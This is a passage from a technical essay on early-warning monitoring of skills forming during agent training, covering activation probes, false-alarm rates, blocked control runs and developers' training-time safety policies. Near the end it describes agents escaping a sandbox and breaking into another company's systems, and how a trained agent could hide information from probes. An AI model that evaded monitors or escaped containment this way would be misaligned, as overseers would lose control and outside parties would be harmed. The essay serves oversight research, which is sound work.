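Part of the delay arises because the agent keeps training while the team checks the result. The agent gets closer to acquiring the skill only as it takes more steps, so the time left to act doesn't shrink while the run is paused. The team could pause at the first alarm and confirm it on the same checkpoint, using new scenes. They would not have to wait for another checkpoint, but every false alarm would stop the run. Pausing at every checkpoint until the probes finish would also remove the computation delay, but it would add 200 hours to a 240-hour run.

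Closer checkpoints help as well. With one every 10 million steps, or 14.4 minutes, both waits shrink to 0.24 hours:

| Procedure | Window with a 300-million-step lead | Window with a 100-million-step lead |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints every 50 million steps | 3.8 hours | −1.0 hour |
| The same, pausing at the first alarm | 5.0 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Checkpoints every 10 million steps | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours |
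| The same, pausing at the first alarm | 6.0 hours | 1.2 hours |

Once checkpoints are this close together, the hour of computation is the largest delay. Saving checkpoints even more often would gain the team less than half an hour, so speeding up the probes would help more.

### Denser and adaptive checkpointing

Storing more checkpoints takes little disk space for a small agent. A network with 50 million parameters takes up about 200 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so 1,000 copies fit in 200 gigabytes. For a model with 10 billion parameters at two bytes each, 1,000 copies would need 20 terabytes.

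Probing every checkpoint is harder. If each checkpoint takes an hour to process and a new one arrives every 14.4 minutes, the team needs five sets of machines in parallel. Each checkpoint would also need 12 million steps of scenes, more than the 10 million steps that the agent trains on between checkpoints. In Billa's study, probing took about 146 of the 231 GPU-hours. Billa estimates that probing about 50 checkpoints per model, around the time the skills appeared, would have been enough and taken about 30 GPU-hours, but he could identify that period only afterwards.

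A fixed schedule can easily save the most checkpoints at the wrong time. Billa saved one every 100 steps up to step 10,000, every 500 up to step 50,000 and every 2,000 after that. This worked well for most tasks, but the ability to solve the hardest multiplication problems emerged between steps 43,000 and 56,000, when checkpoints were far apart. The same problem occurs on a larger scale with public language models. In OLMo-2, Howe found the precursor of induction at 1 billion training tokens and the skill itself at 21 billion, the next checkpoint that could show it. The true gap between them could be almost anything up to 20 billion tokens. An open-ended agent may also learn its most surprising skills late, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did with box surfing.

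The ramp team could instead save a copy every 5 million steps and keep only the most recent 40, which cover the last 200 million steps, along with the regular checkpoints. It would run the full set of probes on the regular checkpoints as before. If a score jumped, the team could probe the recent copies to see whether the score had climbed steadily or spiked once. A steady climb would confirm the change without further training, but it would not rule out a mistake in the labels or scenes, since that would affect every copy in the same way.

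The team could probe more often after certain changes that take little compute to detect. Three obvious ones are a rise in rare but rewarded behaviour, a shift in the tasks the generator produces, and a jump in a label-free measure. After any of these, the team could probe every 10 million steps for the next half-day and then return to the normal schedule. In a system like XLand's, the team should also save a copy just before and just after one agent's parameters overwrite another's, to tell a copied skill from a learned one. Some skills will emerge without any of these changes, so the regular checkpoints still need the full set of probes.

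## Setting an alarm and measuring its errors

The more concepts and checkpoints a team probes, the more often a score will jump by chance. Before the run starts, the team therefore has to decide how large a jump must be and how long it must last to count as an alarm, and which behaviour would confirm the alarm. It also has to measure how often the alarm goes off when no skill is coming. Few studies of early warning have done this. Howe's *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint on small models, did it by training some models that could not acquire the skill.

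### From a score to an alarm

Suppose the ramp team picks one layer for each concept in advance and measures each new probe score by z_t, its rise in standard deviations above the run's own baseline. A simple rule raises an alarm when

$$z_t > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad z_{t-1} > \tau$$

where τ is the threshold. The condition on the previous checkpoint is a persistence rule, which filters out isolated spikes.

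If the scores are normally distributed, about 0.1 per cent of readings should exceed a threshold of 3.1 standard deviations above the average when nothing has changed. But this assumes that the team knows the probe's true average and standard deviation. If it estimates both from 21 checkpoints, the false alarm rate is about 0.34 per cent, and the team needs a threshold of about 3.6 standard deviations to bring the rate back to 0.1 per cent. For a probe that averages 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.03, that threshold is a score of 0.41.

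Some alarms require a longer run of positive readings. The one in *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) requires five in a row, and a gap in the recording restarts the count. The paper reports persistent false alerts per patient, which is more useful to a hospital than the rate per reading. The patients without strokes had on average only 12.7 usable readings in one dataset and 7.8 in the other, so they had few chances to produce five positive ones in a row. A false-alarm rate from such short recordings would underestimate the rate for longer ones. For the same reason, the ramp team can't measure false alarms on one-day runs and expect the same number over ten days.

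The event needs an equally firm criterion. Even the ramp team's threshold of 50 successes in 100 test worlds leaves room for error, because an agent with a true success rate of 45 per cent has about an 18 per cent chance of reaching it on any one test. Frequent testing will therefore tend to date the event too early. Requiring the result at several checkpoints in a row reduces this error. Howe twice tried defining the event as reaching half of the model's maximum performance, but outliers distorted the result, so the preprint uses absolute criteria instead. The maximum is also unknown during a live run.

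The team should also give each alarm an expiry date. Without one, the team could count an alarm on day two as correct because the agent learned to use ramps on day nine.

### How many alarms are true

With 40 concepts, one layer per concept and 200 checkpoints, the ramp team takes

$$40 \times 200 = 8{,}000$$

readings. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing the threshold by mistake, and a single crossing is enough for an alarm, the team can expect eight false alarms per run. Suppose that two skills on its list emerge and the probes catch 80 per cent of such skills. The expected number of true alarms is 1.6, so the share of alarms that are true is

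$$\frac{1.6}{1.6 + 8} \approx 17\%$$

This share depends heavily on the number of readings and the number of skills that emerge:

| Assumptions | False alarms | True alarms | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8 | 1.6 | 17% |
| An alarm from any of the 10 layers, with no extra skills caught | 80 | 1.6 | 2% |
| The error rate is really 0.34%, because of the short baseline | 27 | 1.6 | 6% |
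| Five listed skills emerge instead of two | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| A higher threshold cuts the error rate to 0.01% and detection to 60% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 60% |

The last row shows why a team might accept missing more skills. How many more it has to miss to reduce false alarms depends on the signal. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a study of sudden changes in ecosystems, a signal based on rising variance had a false-alarm rate of 49 per cent in simulation when set to catch 90 per cent of transitions.

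An alarm with a low error rate can still be wrong most of the time. In the main ramp calculation, a reading has only a 0.1 per cent chance of crossing the threshold if no skill is coming, yet 83 per cent of the alarms are false. Confusing these two probabilities is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, show that a related mistake affects tests of warning signals. They simulated animal populations under constant conditions and selected 266 that had collapsed by chance. Before the collapse, variance and autocorrelation (how closely each value resembles the one before) tended to rise more in these populations than in the simulations as a whole. A population that collapses by chance has to move quickly away from its usual size, and that movement looks like a warning signal.

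The same could happen with an agent that discovers a skill by chance. A lucky streak of ramp crossings might raise a probe score shortly before training strengthens the behaviour. If researchers study only runs in which the agent learned the skill, the rise looks like a reliable warning, even if agents in other runs have similar streaks and never learn it. Boettiger and Hastings conclude that the only remedy is replication, including the cases where nothing happened.

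### Two crossings in a row

A persistence rule would prevent almost all false alarms if errors at neighbouring checkpoints are independent. The chance of two mistaken crossings in a row would be 0.001², or one in a million, and the ramp team would expect one false alarm in about 125 runs.

But neighbouring checkpoints are not independent. Their networks have nearly the same parameters, and a mistake in the labels or scenes affects them all. Suppose that after each mistaken crossing, the next reading has a 50 per cent chance of crossing too. The eight mistaken crossings then come in about four bursts, two of which last at least two checkpoints. The persistence rule therefore halves the number of false alarms instead of dividing it by about 1,000.

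Factories also have to set alarms on measurements that are correlated over time. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) describes a production line where workers take temperature samples about 30 times an hour. A standard control chart signals a fault when a sample average is more than three standard deviations from normal. If the averages were independent, a false alarm would occur about once in 370 samples, or every 12.3 hours. The real temperatures were correlated, and the charts would have stopped the line far more often than the factory's existing rules did.

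The ramp team can make its readings more independent by checking a jump on a separate set of scenes, with its own labels where possible. Waiting longer between the two readings also helps, but it shortens the usable window. The team could measure the correlation between readings during a quiet part of the run, although a change in the tasks may alter it.

### Howe's test case, induction

Howe's preprint tracks induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. If a text has mentioned "Lena Okafor" and "Lena" appears again, a model with this ability predicts "Okafor" next.

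The mechanism uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position in the text to another. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the process into five steps. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, attends from "Okafor" to the word before it and copies "Lena" into the information stored at the position of "Okafor". When "Lena" appears again, a head in the second layer attends to the position that stores the matching "Lena" and copies "Okafor" from there to the output. The last three steps, from reading the right information to copying the answer, form the induction head.

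Researchers can detect an induction head by feeding the model a random sequence of n tokens twice. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=n+1}^{2n} \alpha(x_i, x_{i-n+1})$$

where α is how strongly the head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. In the model that Aoyama and colleagues use as an illustration, this score rose slightly before accuracy on the repeated sequence, because accuracy ignores an answer until it becomes the model's top choice. Someone who dates the event by accuracy will therefore measure a slightly longer lead.

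The previous-token head is a natural precursor because the induction head depends on it. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed and recorded when each part formed. Models whose previous-token heads formed earlier also tended to acquire induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is a perfect match). The previous-token head formed a median of 975 steps before the model acquired induction, or about 15 per cent of training.

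At its best, a rule based on the ordinary training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its lead was only 50 steps, so it detected the skill about when the skill appeared. A rule can therefore have a high correlation and still give a useless warning, and Howe recommends always reporting the correlation together with the lead.

A formula can also predict the timing before training starts. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads form after about

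$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates, where B is the number of texts in each batch and C is the number of tokens in each text. With a batch of 16 and texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed timing across many training setups. But it gives the same answer for all 30 of Howe's runs, so it can't tell which will acquire induction sooner. A precursor has to add that information to be worth monitoring.

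### Blocked runs and a trap

To measure false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn induction. A run can be blocked in this way by removing the training signal that the skill needs or by restricting the architecture. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) found that induction heads never form in one-layer models, which have no second layer to use what the previous-token head has copied.

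Howe then designed a harder test, an artificial language in which knowing the previous token helps predict the next one even without any repeated pattern. A previous-token head is therefore useful in this language whether or not the model ever learns induction. An alarm based on that head alone went off in all 10 blocked runs.

The fix was to require both the previous-token head and a partial improvement in the relevant behaviour at the same checkpoint. This combined alarm gave no false alarms in either type of language. In the trap language, it also perfectly matched the order in which the models acquired induction. But the alarm now relies partly on behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence that internal changes alone can warn of a skill. For the ramp team, the equivalent would be to require both a jump in a ramp probe and a rise in the number of ramps the agent pushes against walls.

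The combined alarm never went off in the 33 blocked runs. That is a good result, but 33 runs are too few to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as about 9 per cent per run. At that rate, 40 alarms would together average three or four false alarms per run.

### Blind tests and the 84 per cent rule

Howe used the precursor to forecast a range of likely times for the event. The ranges contained the actual time in all 15 held-out runs, although this test was not blind. Howe then froze the rule, recorded it in a public code repository, and trained models in two new configurations. The forecast was right in all 10 runs of one configuration and 9 of 10 runs of the other.

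A fixed lead in steps turned out not to be general, because the lead depended on the learning rate and the batch size. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a more stable pattern, in which the precursor appeared at about 84 per cent of the time to emergence. This gives

$$t_{\text{event}} \approx 1.19 \times t_{\text{alarm}}$$

with a forecast range of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. An alarm at step 5,000 would put the event between steps 5,550 and 6,800, most likely near 5,950. The range is about as wide as the full spread across the 80 runs. Howe recorded it in advance and tested it on five runs with a new learning rate, and all five events fell inside it.

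If the ramp agent followed this rule, the warning for a skill that emerged at step 6.3 billion would come about 990 million steps, or almost 24 hours, earlier. A skill that emerged before step 900 million would leave the team no time to confirm the alarm. Nobody knows why the figure is 84 per cent, or whether it holds for any other skill. The models were tiny, Howe trained them all on one consumer graphics card, and no independent group has reported repeating the work.

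### Where Howe's method failed

The preprint's table of failures includes four results that met conditions Howe had set in advance for abandoning a claim. Most of these concern grokking. Across 466 grokking runs, Howe found no forecast that kept false alarms to 5 per cent. Some of the blocked runs gave stronger signals than runs that acquired the skill, so a threshold high enough to exclude the blocked runs also excluded some that had acquired the skill.

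Thresholds fitted on one kind of grokking task also failed on another. Howe reports a trade-off between keeping false alarms low and coping with a changed training recipe, so a team has to recheck each monitor after such a change. Having few blocked runs makes the problem worse. With only one blocked run, a threshold set just above its highest score cannot produce a false alarm on that run, so Howe required a minimum number of blocked runs before fitting a threshold.

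A label-free probe also looked promising at first. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026), a companion paper by Howe, describes grokking experiments in which researchers push a network towards a particular internal structure. A follow-up test showed that the probe was responding to this intervention, not to the approach of the skill. Changes in the tasks could cause the same kind of false alarm in the ramp run.

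On the public Pythia language models, the previous-token head appeared before induction, but the ordinary loss was a better guide than Howe had predicted. The probe's advantage over the loss, which takes much less work to measure, may therefore be smaller outside the artificial languages.

### An accurate monitor with no lead

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) measured both the errors and the timing of a different kind of alarm. They trained language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data that can cause emergent misalignment, such as risky financial advice. Every 10 training steps, they measured how far the model's activations had moved along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. A fitted model used these measurements to predict the share of the language model's answers that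 would be misaligned. The alarm went off when the predicted share passed 6 per cent, and the event it was meant to detect was the measured share passing 6 per cent.

The monitor missed 1.8 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0 per cent of safe ones. But in the 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the event in only four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in the other four, so its median lead was zero. Nghiem and colleagues therefore present it as a low-compute way to decide when to run full behavioural tests.

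All five wrongly flagged checkpoints came from runs that later became dangerous, so these were arguably early warnings. The 12 runs that stayed safe had no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 12 runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of around 20 per cent per run.

As in Howe's grokking tests, the thresholds transferred poorly. The researchers fitted the monitor on runs that trained only a small set of added weights. On runs that updated all the weights, it still ranked checkpoints well but missed about 21.5 per cent of the dangerous ones. In those runs, the activations shifted almost fully within 10 steps instead of about 60. On one larger model, the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint, and refitting it on data from that model reduced the misses to 16.4 per cent. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and refitting did not make it reliable.

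### When the tasks keep changing

Howe could recheck a monitor after each change of recipe because the recipe stayed fixed within a run. In open-ended training, the tasks keep changing during the run, and even a small change can greatly alter when a skill appears. In one version of hide-and-seek, Baker and colleagues gave the hiders food that kept reappearing inside a central square. When the square's side was one-sixth of the arena's, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square after about 15 billion samples (single steps of experience). When it was one-fifth, they needed 45 billion. When it was one-quarter, they ignored the food and built a small fort to protect themselves.

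In language models, timing also depends on the training data. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) finds that induction circuits in models with about 1 billion parameters reached their final size after 20 to 23 billion tokens on one dataset, but after roughly 6 billion on another. Each model was trained only once, so some of this difference could be due to chance.

Changing tasks also make the 84 per cent rule ambiguous, because it isn't clear when to start counting. Suppose ramps first appear in the ramp agent's worlds at step 4 billion and an alarm goes off at step 6 billion. Counting from the start of training puts the event at about step 7.1 billion, 27 hours after the alarm. Counting from the first ramp puts it at about step 6.4 billion, nine hours after the alarm. A task generator that introduces ramps gradually would leave no obvious starting point.

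A team with only one large run can't check its rule against other seeds. It might estimate normal variation from an earlier part of the run, but it can't learn how often a particular jump leads to a skill that has never appeared. Smaller runs can help the team choose signals, but the threshold failures above suggest that it should refit the thresholds on the large run.

The lack of a known precursor is harder to solve. Howe knew that induction depends on a previous-token head because other researchers had already worked out the mechanism, but nobody had even thought of box surfing as a skill. Guessing precursors can also go wrong. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* reports that behavioural tests meant to predict whether language models would scheme had low to medium predictive power, and that the harder versions were uninformative or actively misleading.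 In the ramp run, a team can at most choose probable precursors and measure how often each one raises a false alarm.

### Blocked runs for a ramp agent

Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful part of the method for other developers to adopt. For the ramp skill, the team could build them by changing the physics of the worlds:

| Change to the training worlds | False alarms it can reveal | Weakness |
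|---|---|---|
| Fix every ramp to the ground, out of reach of the walls | Jumps caused by noise or changing tasks | Too easy, because the agent never learns to handle ramps |
| Make ramps movable but too slippery to climb | Jumps caused by handling ramps | The agent may learn to ignore them |
| Make ramps slippery but useful for blocking gaps in a wall | Jumps caused by another skill that uses the same information | Someone has to think of the other use |

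The last of these is the equivalent of Howe's trap language. The agent would have a good reason to represent whether a ramp is touching a wall, but it could never use a ramp to cross one. This overlap occurs naturally in hide-and-seek, where the agents also learned to drag ramps away and lock them, which requires much of the same information about ramps as climbing them does.

A run in which the skill merely failed to appear is weaker evidence that an alarm was false. When Baker and colleagues trained agents with a value network that received only the agents' own observations, the agents never progressed beyond ramp use within the available computing budget. They might have done so with more training, so an alarm for ramp defence that seemed false could have been correct but very early.

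In open-ended training, blocking one skill also changes the rest of the run. A task generator that adapts to the agent will stop producing tasks that require crossing walls, and the agent will practise something else. In hide-and-seek, if the seekers couldn't use ramps, the hiders would have no reason to lock them, and the later strategies would probably not develop either. The team could replay the task sequence from an ordinary run, but those tasks would no longer match the blocked agent's abilities.

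To show with 95 per cent confidence that an alarm's false-alarm rate is below 5 per cent per run, the team needs 59 blocked runs with no false alarms. At ten days each, these would take 590 days one after another, or ten days in parallel with 59 times the computing power of the main run. They would cover only the ramp skill. The team cannot run the same test for a skill it has not thought of, because it would not know what to block.

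The team can run a partial check with less compute by adding decoy concepts to the live run, such as the colour of the floor in worlds where colour never affects the reward. With 40 decoys, one layer each and 200 checkpoints, an error rate of 0.1 per cent should produce about eight crossings. If the team sees 30, its threshold is too low for the current tasks, and it can raise the threshold without waiting for another run. But decoys can't reveal a trap, because the agent has no use for them, unlike a ramp, which it may use in several ways.

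## Following up an alarm with behavioural tests

When a probe score jumps, the team next tests what the agent can do. The team could instead skip the probes and test behaviour at every checkpoint. That method measures the skill directly and needs no concept labels or control tasks, so probes have to improve on it to be worth using.

### Graded tests on every checkpoint

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* reports that the company runs evaluations throughout a model's training. The ramp team could do the same with a suite of 40 tasks. With 100 test worlds per task and 500 steps per world, testing each checkpoint would take 2 million steps, a sixth of the 12 million that the probe scenes need.

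The suite should give partial credit, such as one point for each of five stages of a ramp crossing. If the average score rises from 1.2 points to 2.6, the team can see progress even if the agent has never completed a crossing. In Hex, a graded score (how highly the agent rated the correct move) rose first, followed by the pass rate and then the concept probes.

To compare the two methods fairly, the team has to run both on the same checkpoints and set their thresholds to give the same number of false alarms. If the suite raises its alarm at step 6.0 billion and the probes raise theirs at step 5.9 billion, the probes have raised the alarm two checkpoints earlier but used about six times as many steps.

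Probes are more likely to help when the agent has the parts of a skill but rarely combines them. If the agent crosses a wall by ramp once in 1,000 attempts, a test with 100 worlds will usually miss it. Partial credit for moving ramps may not help, because an agent that pushes ramps for other reasons earns the same points.

The test tasks may also not require the skill. If every test wall has a doorway, the agent will probably use it, even if it has learned another way past the wall. Or the agent's usual instructions may not bring out an ability it has. XLand's agents, for example, receive each goal as text, and an agent might not connect a new kind of goal with something it can already do.

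### An ability that ordinary prompts missed

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) found this last problem in a small diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. They trained it on 2,048 images each of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. At successive checkpoints they prompted it for small blue circles, which were not in its training data, and used a separate classifier to check the colour and size of the results.

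With ordinary requests, some of the five training runs produced small blue circles almost every time from about step 8,000, and the others never did. Two other methods worked in every run from about step 6,000. The researchers either added the component for "blue" to the model's activations or asked for a stronger blue, changing the requested mix of red, green and blue from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

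Neither method worked much before step 6,000, so the methods were not simply adding the missing ability. The researchers also took the part of the finished model that reads the request and put it into earlier checkpoints. With this change, ordinary requests began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. Later training had apparently taught the model mainly to connect the request with an ability it already had.

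The gap can be much longer on more realistic data. One model was trained on photographs of faces that included no women wearing hats. Editing its activations began to produce images of women in hats at around step 500,000, but ordinary requests for them still failed after 2 million steps.

These results show that a failed test can't rule out a skill, but they are weaker evidence that probes can give early warning. Park and colleagues found that the hidden ability arrived suddenly, and they did not demonstrate any internal sign of it before step 6,000. The change was also visible in behaviour, because a plot of the images' colour accuracy against their size accuracy turned sharply at about the step where the edits began to work. The turn was not visible in overall accuracy, but a test that graded colour and size separately could have detected it without access to activations.

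Later studies found similar gaps in Billa's small transformers and in the Sokoban agent. When researchers inserted part of the right plan into the Sokoban agent, it solved some levels that it otherwise always failed. They edited only the finished agent, so nobody knows how early in training this would have worked.

### Forecasting a skill by fine-tuning

A team can also measure how much further training a model needs before it shows a skill. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this to forecast language models' capabilities in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They used saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four standard tests: MMLU (exam questions), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). On all four, the smallest model stayed at or near chance throughout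 its training, while the larger two eventually improved.

Fine-tuning a checkpoint on a task made the improvement begin in weaker models, and more examples moved it earlier still. The researchers described performance as

$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(E - L,\, 0) + B$$

where L is the model's loss on its original training data, B is performance at chance and A is the rate of improvement. E is the loss at which performance starts to rise. It depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

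$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

They fitted k, α, C and the other constants on the smallest model's checkpoints. To forecast when a model would begin to succeed without fine-tuning, they then reduced D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats of the true point. A nat is a unit of loss, and a difference of 0.1 nats changes the probability a model typically gives to the right token by about 10 per cent. The researchers also left out the later checkpoints to measure how far ahead the method worked. On MMLU, the first model to show the skill had used 4.3 times as much training compute as the best model used to make the forecast. The ratio was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

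The 0.1-nat target is fairly loose. In a separate forecast for LLaMA 2 on APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Snell and colleagues predict that improvement starts at a loss about 0.15 nats lower than the largest model's. They estimate that this would take about 325 billion parameters, compared with that model's 70 billion, so at that scale a small error in loss means a large error in model size. Nobody could check the forecast, because no LLaMA 2 model of that size exists.

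If a factor of 1.9 held in the ramp run, the team could forecast a skill due at step 6.3 billion from a checkpoint at about step 3.3 billion, three days earlier. No probe in the game-playing studies has a demonstrated lead that long. But transfer to open-ended agents is untested, and an agent has no equivalent of L because its reward depends on tasks that keep changing. The researchers also warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents that must combine many skills.

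The ramp team could instead measure how many practice steps a copy of each checkpoint needs before it passes the 50-in-100 test. If the number falls from 80 million at checkpoint 60 to 20 million at checkpoint 80 and 5 million at checkpoint 100, the agent is getting closer to the skill, even if it never uses a ramp in ordinary training.

Snell and colleagues don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability that is already there or speeds up its formation. The tool-switching study showed that reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on, so the team learns very little from a copy that never succeeds.

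### From an alarm to a decision

Suppose the score of the probe for "this ramp would reach the top of that wall" jumps at checkpoint 90. The team saves that checkpoint and its neighbours, including any recent ones that the system would otherwise delete. It then probes them on newly built scenes, using labels from a separately written function where possible. If the jump disappears, the team clears the alarm.

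If the jump remains, the team builds worlds in which a ramp is the only way over the wall and uses them to test checkpoints from before and after the jump. It should give the agent every reasonable chance to succeed, for example by placing a ramp half a metre from the wall or by pushing the activations along the probe's direction. Failure doesn't show that the alarm was false, because an early warning should come before the agent can do the task.

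The team then fine-tunes copies on these worlds. It might train three copies of checkpoint 90, and three of checkpoint 70 as a control, for 20 million steps each. At the main run's speed, this takes 29 minutes on six sets of machines or 2.9 hours on one, which only just fits into the 3.8-hour window of the ramp example. If all six copies learn equally fast, the jump at checkpoint 90 made no difference to learning speed, but the skill is easy to learn and the team should treat it as imminent.

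| Step | What clears the alarm | What keeps it open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe nearby checkpoints on new scenes | The score is back at its usual level | The jump appears at several checkpoints and on both sets of scenes |
| Test in worlds that need the skill | Nothing at this step | A higher graded score than before the jump; 50 successes in 100 means that the agent already has the skill |
| Fine-tune copies from before and after the jump | Every copy succeeds now and then during practice, but none gets close to 50 in 100 | Any copy passes, or the copies never succeed and so have nothing to learn from |

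Even if all three copies of checkpoint 90 fail to learn the skill at the last step, the agent may still be able to learn it. If each copy has a 50% chance of learning the skill in the time allowed, all three will fail one time in eight. Clearance should also expire, perhaps after a day of training, because the agent keeps changing.

If the team clears the alarm, the run continues. If the alarm stays open but the skill is harmless, as climbing a wall probably is, the team can also continue and watch the agent's behaviour more closely. If the skill matters, the team could restrict the run by limiting what the agent can reach, or by fixing the ramps to the ground so the agent no longer gains anything by using them. If copies learn the skill quickly and the safeguards for it are not ready, the safest choice is to pause. Pausing during every follow-up would also be practical, since the eight false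 alarms expected under the simplest alarm rule, at three hours each, would add 24 hours to a ten-day run.

Fine-tuning deliberately gives the copies the skill that worries the team, so they need at least as much isolation as the main run, and the team should delete them afterwards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI similarly suggests using checkpoints from frontier training runs to attack its own sandboxes (the isolated environments in which agents run) only after a safety analysis.

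### Keeping the probes out of training

If the team made the alarm part of training, by taking away reward whenever the ramp probe gives a high reading, the agent could lower the reading without losing the skill. It might store the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read, or in a layer that the team doesn't probe. The team could then no longer take a low reading as evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

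Selection can have the same effect without any penalty. Suppose the team returns to an earlier checkpoint after each alarm and retrains until a run triggers no alarm. If the skill forms every time and the probes detect it 80 per cent of the time, the team will need five attempts on average to get such a run, and its agent will still have the skill. In a system like XLand's, replacing agents that trigger alarms with copies of agents that don't would also select for agents the probes miss.

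OpenAI applies the same principle to its models' written reasoning. The Indian Express reports that, under OpenAI's guidelines, the automated graders that score a model in training should not have access to its step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitors that read that reasoning. A team can protect its probes by keeping their readings out of the reward, the task generator and the choice of which agents to copy. It should also keep a second set of probes that it doesn't use to make decisions about the run.

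### What developers have said about monitoring during training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development if a model reaches a "Critical" capability threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) in August, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The document describes classifiers that inspect a model's activations at every token it generates. The classifiers pass possible problems to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false; otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model,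 and estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored.

Like concept probes, these classifiers use activations, but they monitor for signs of bad conduct as it happens rather than comparing checkpoints to find a skill that is still forming. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. The alert came too late to warn of the escape, but more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

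On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term aim is a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone from another team writes a dissent looking for holes in the argument, and that senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. It also reports that training stops automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and set thresholds that block the run.

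Neither account mentions comparing concept probes across checkpoints as a condition for continuing training. The closest practice is in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which says the company tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps and uses them in deciding whether to continue or modify a run. A team could track a set of probes in the same way, but these flags concern misbehaviour, not the first signs of a new skill. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

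Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors is closer to a probe in its method. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a persona vector is a direction in a model's activations for a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter. Starting from a description of the trait in words, an automated process collects two contrasting groups of activations and subtracts one average from the other:

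$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{no trait}}$$

Developers can then measure how far a model's activations lie along the persona vector v, or subtract some of v to suppress the trait. Repeating the measurement at every checkpoint could show whether the trait strengthens during training. Nghiem and colleagues used a similar method with seven trait directions to monitor for emergent misalignment, but its median lead was zero, so it typically gave no early warning. Like any list of concepts, the method can also miss traits that nobody has named. The textbook presents persona vectors as a tool for monitoring and control, not as a test that a run must pass.

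Outside researchers may soon be able to try checkpoint probing on frontier models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026 and that they can receive model checkpoints where their work requires it. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, and a main aim is to monitor training runs.
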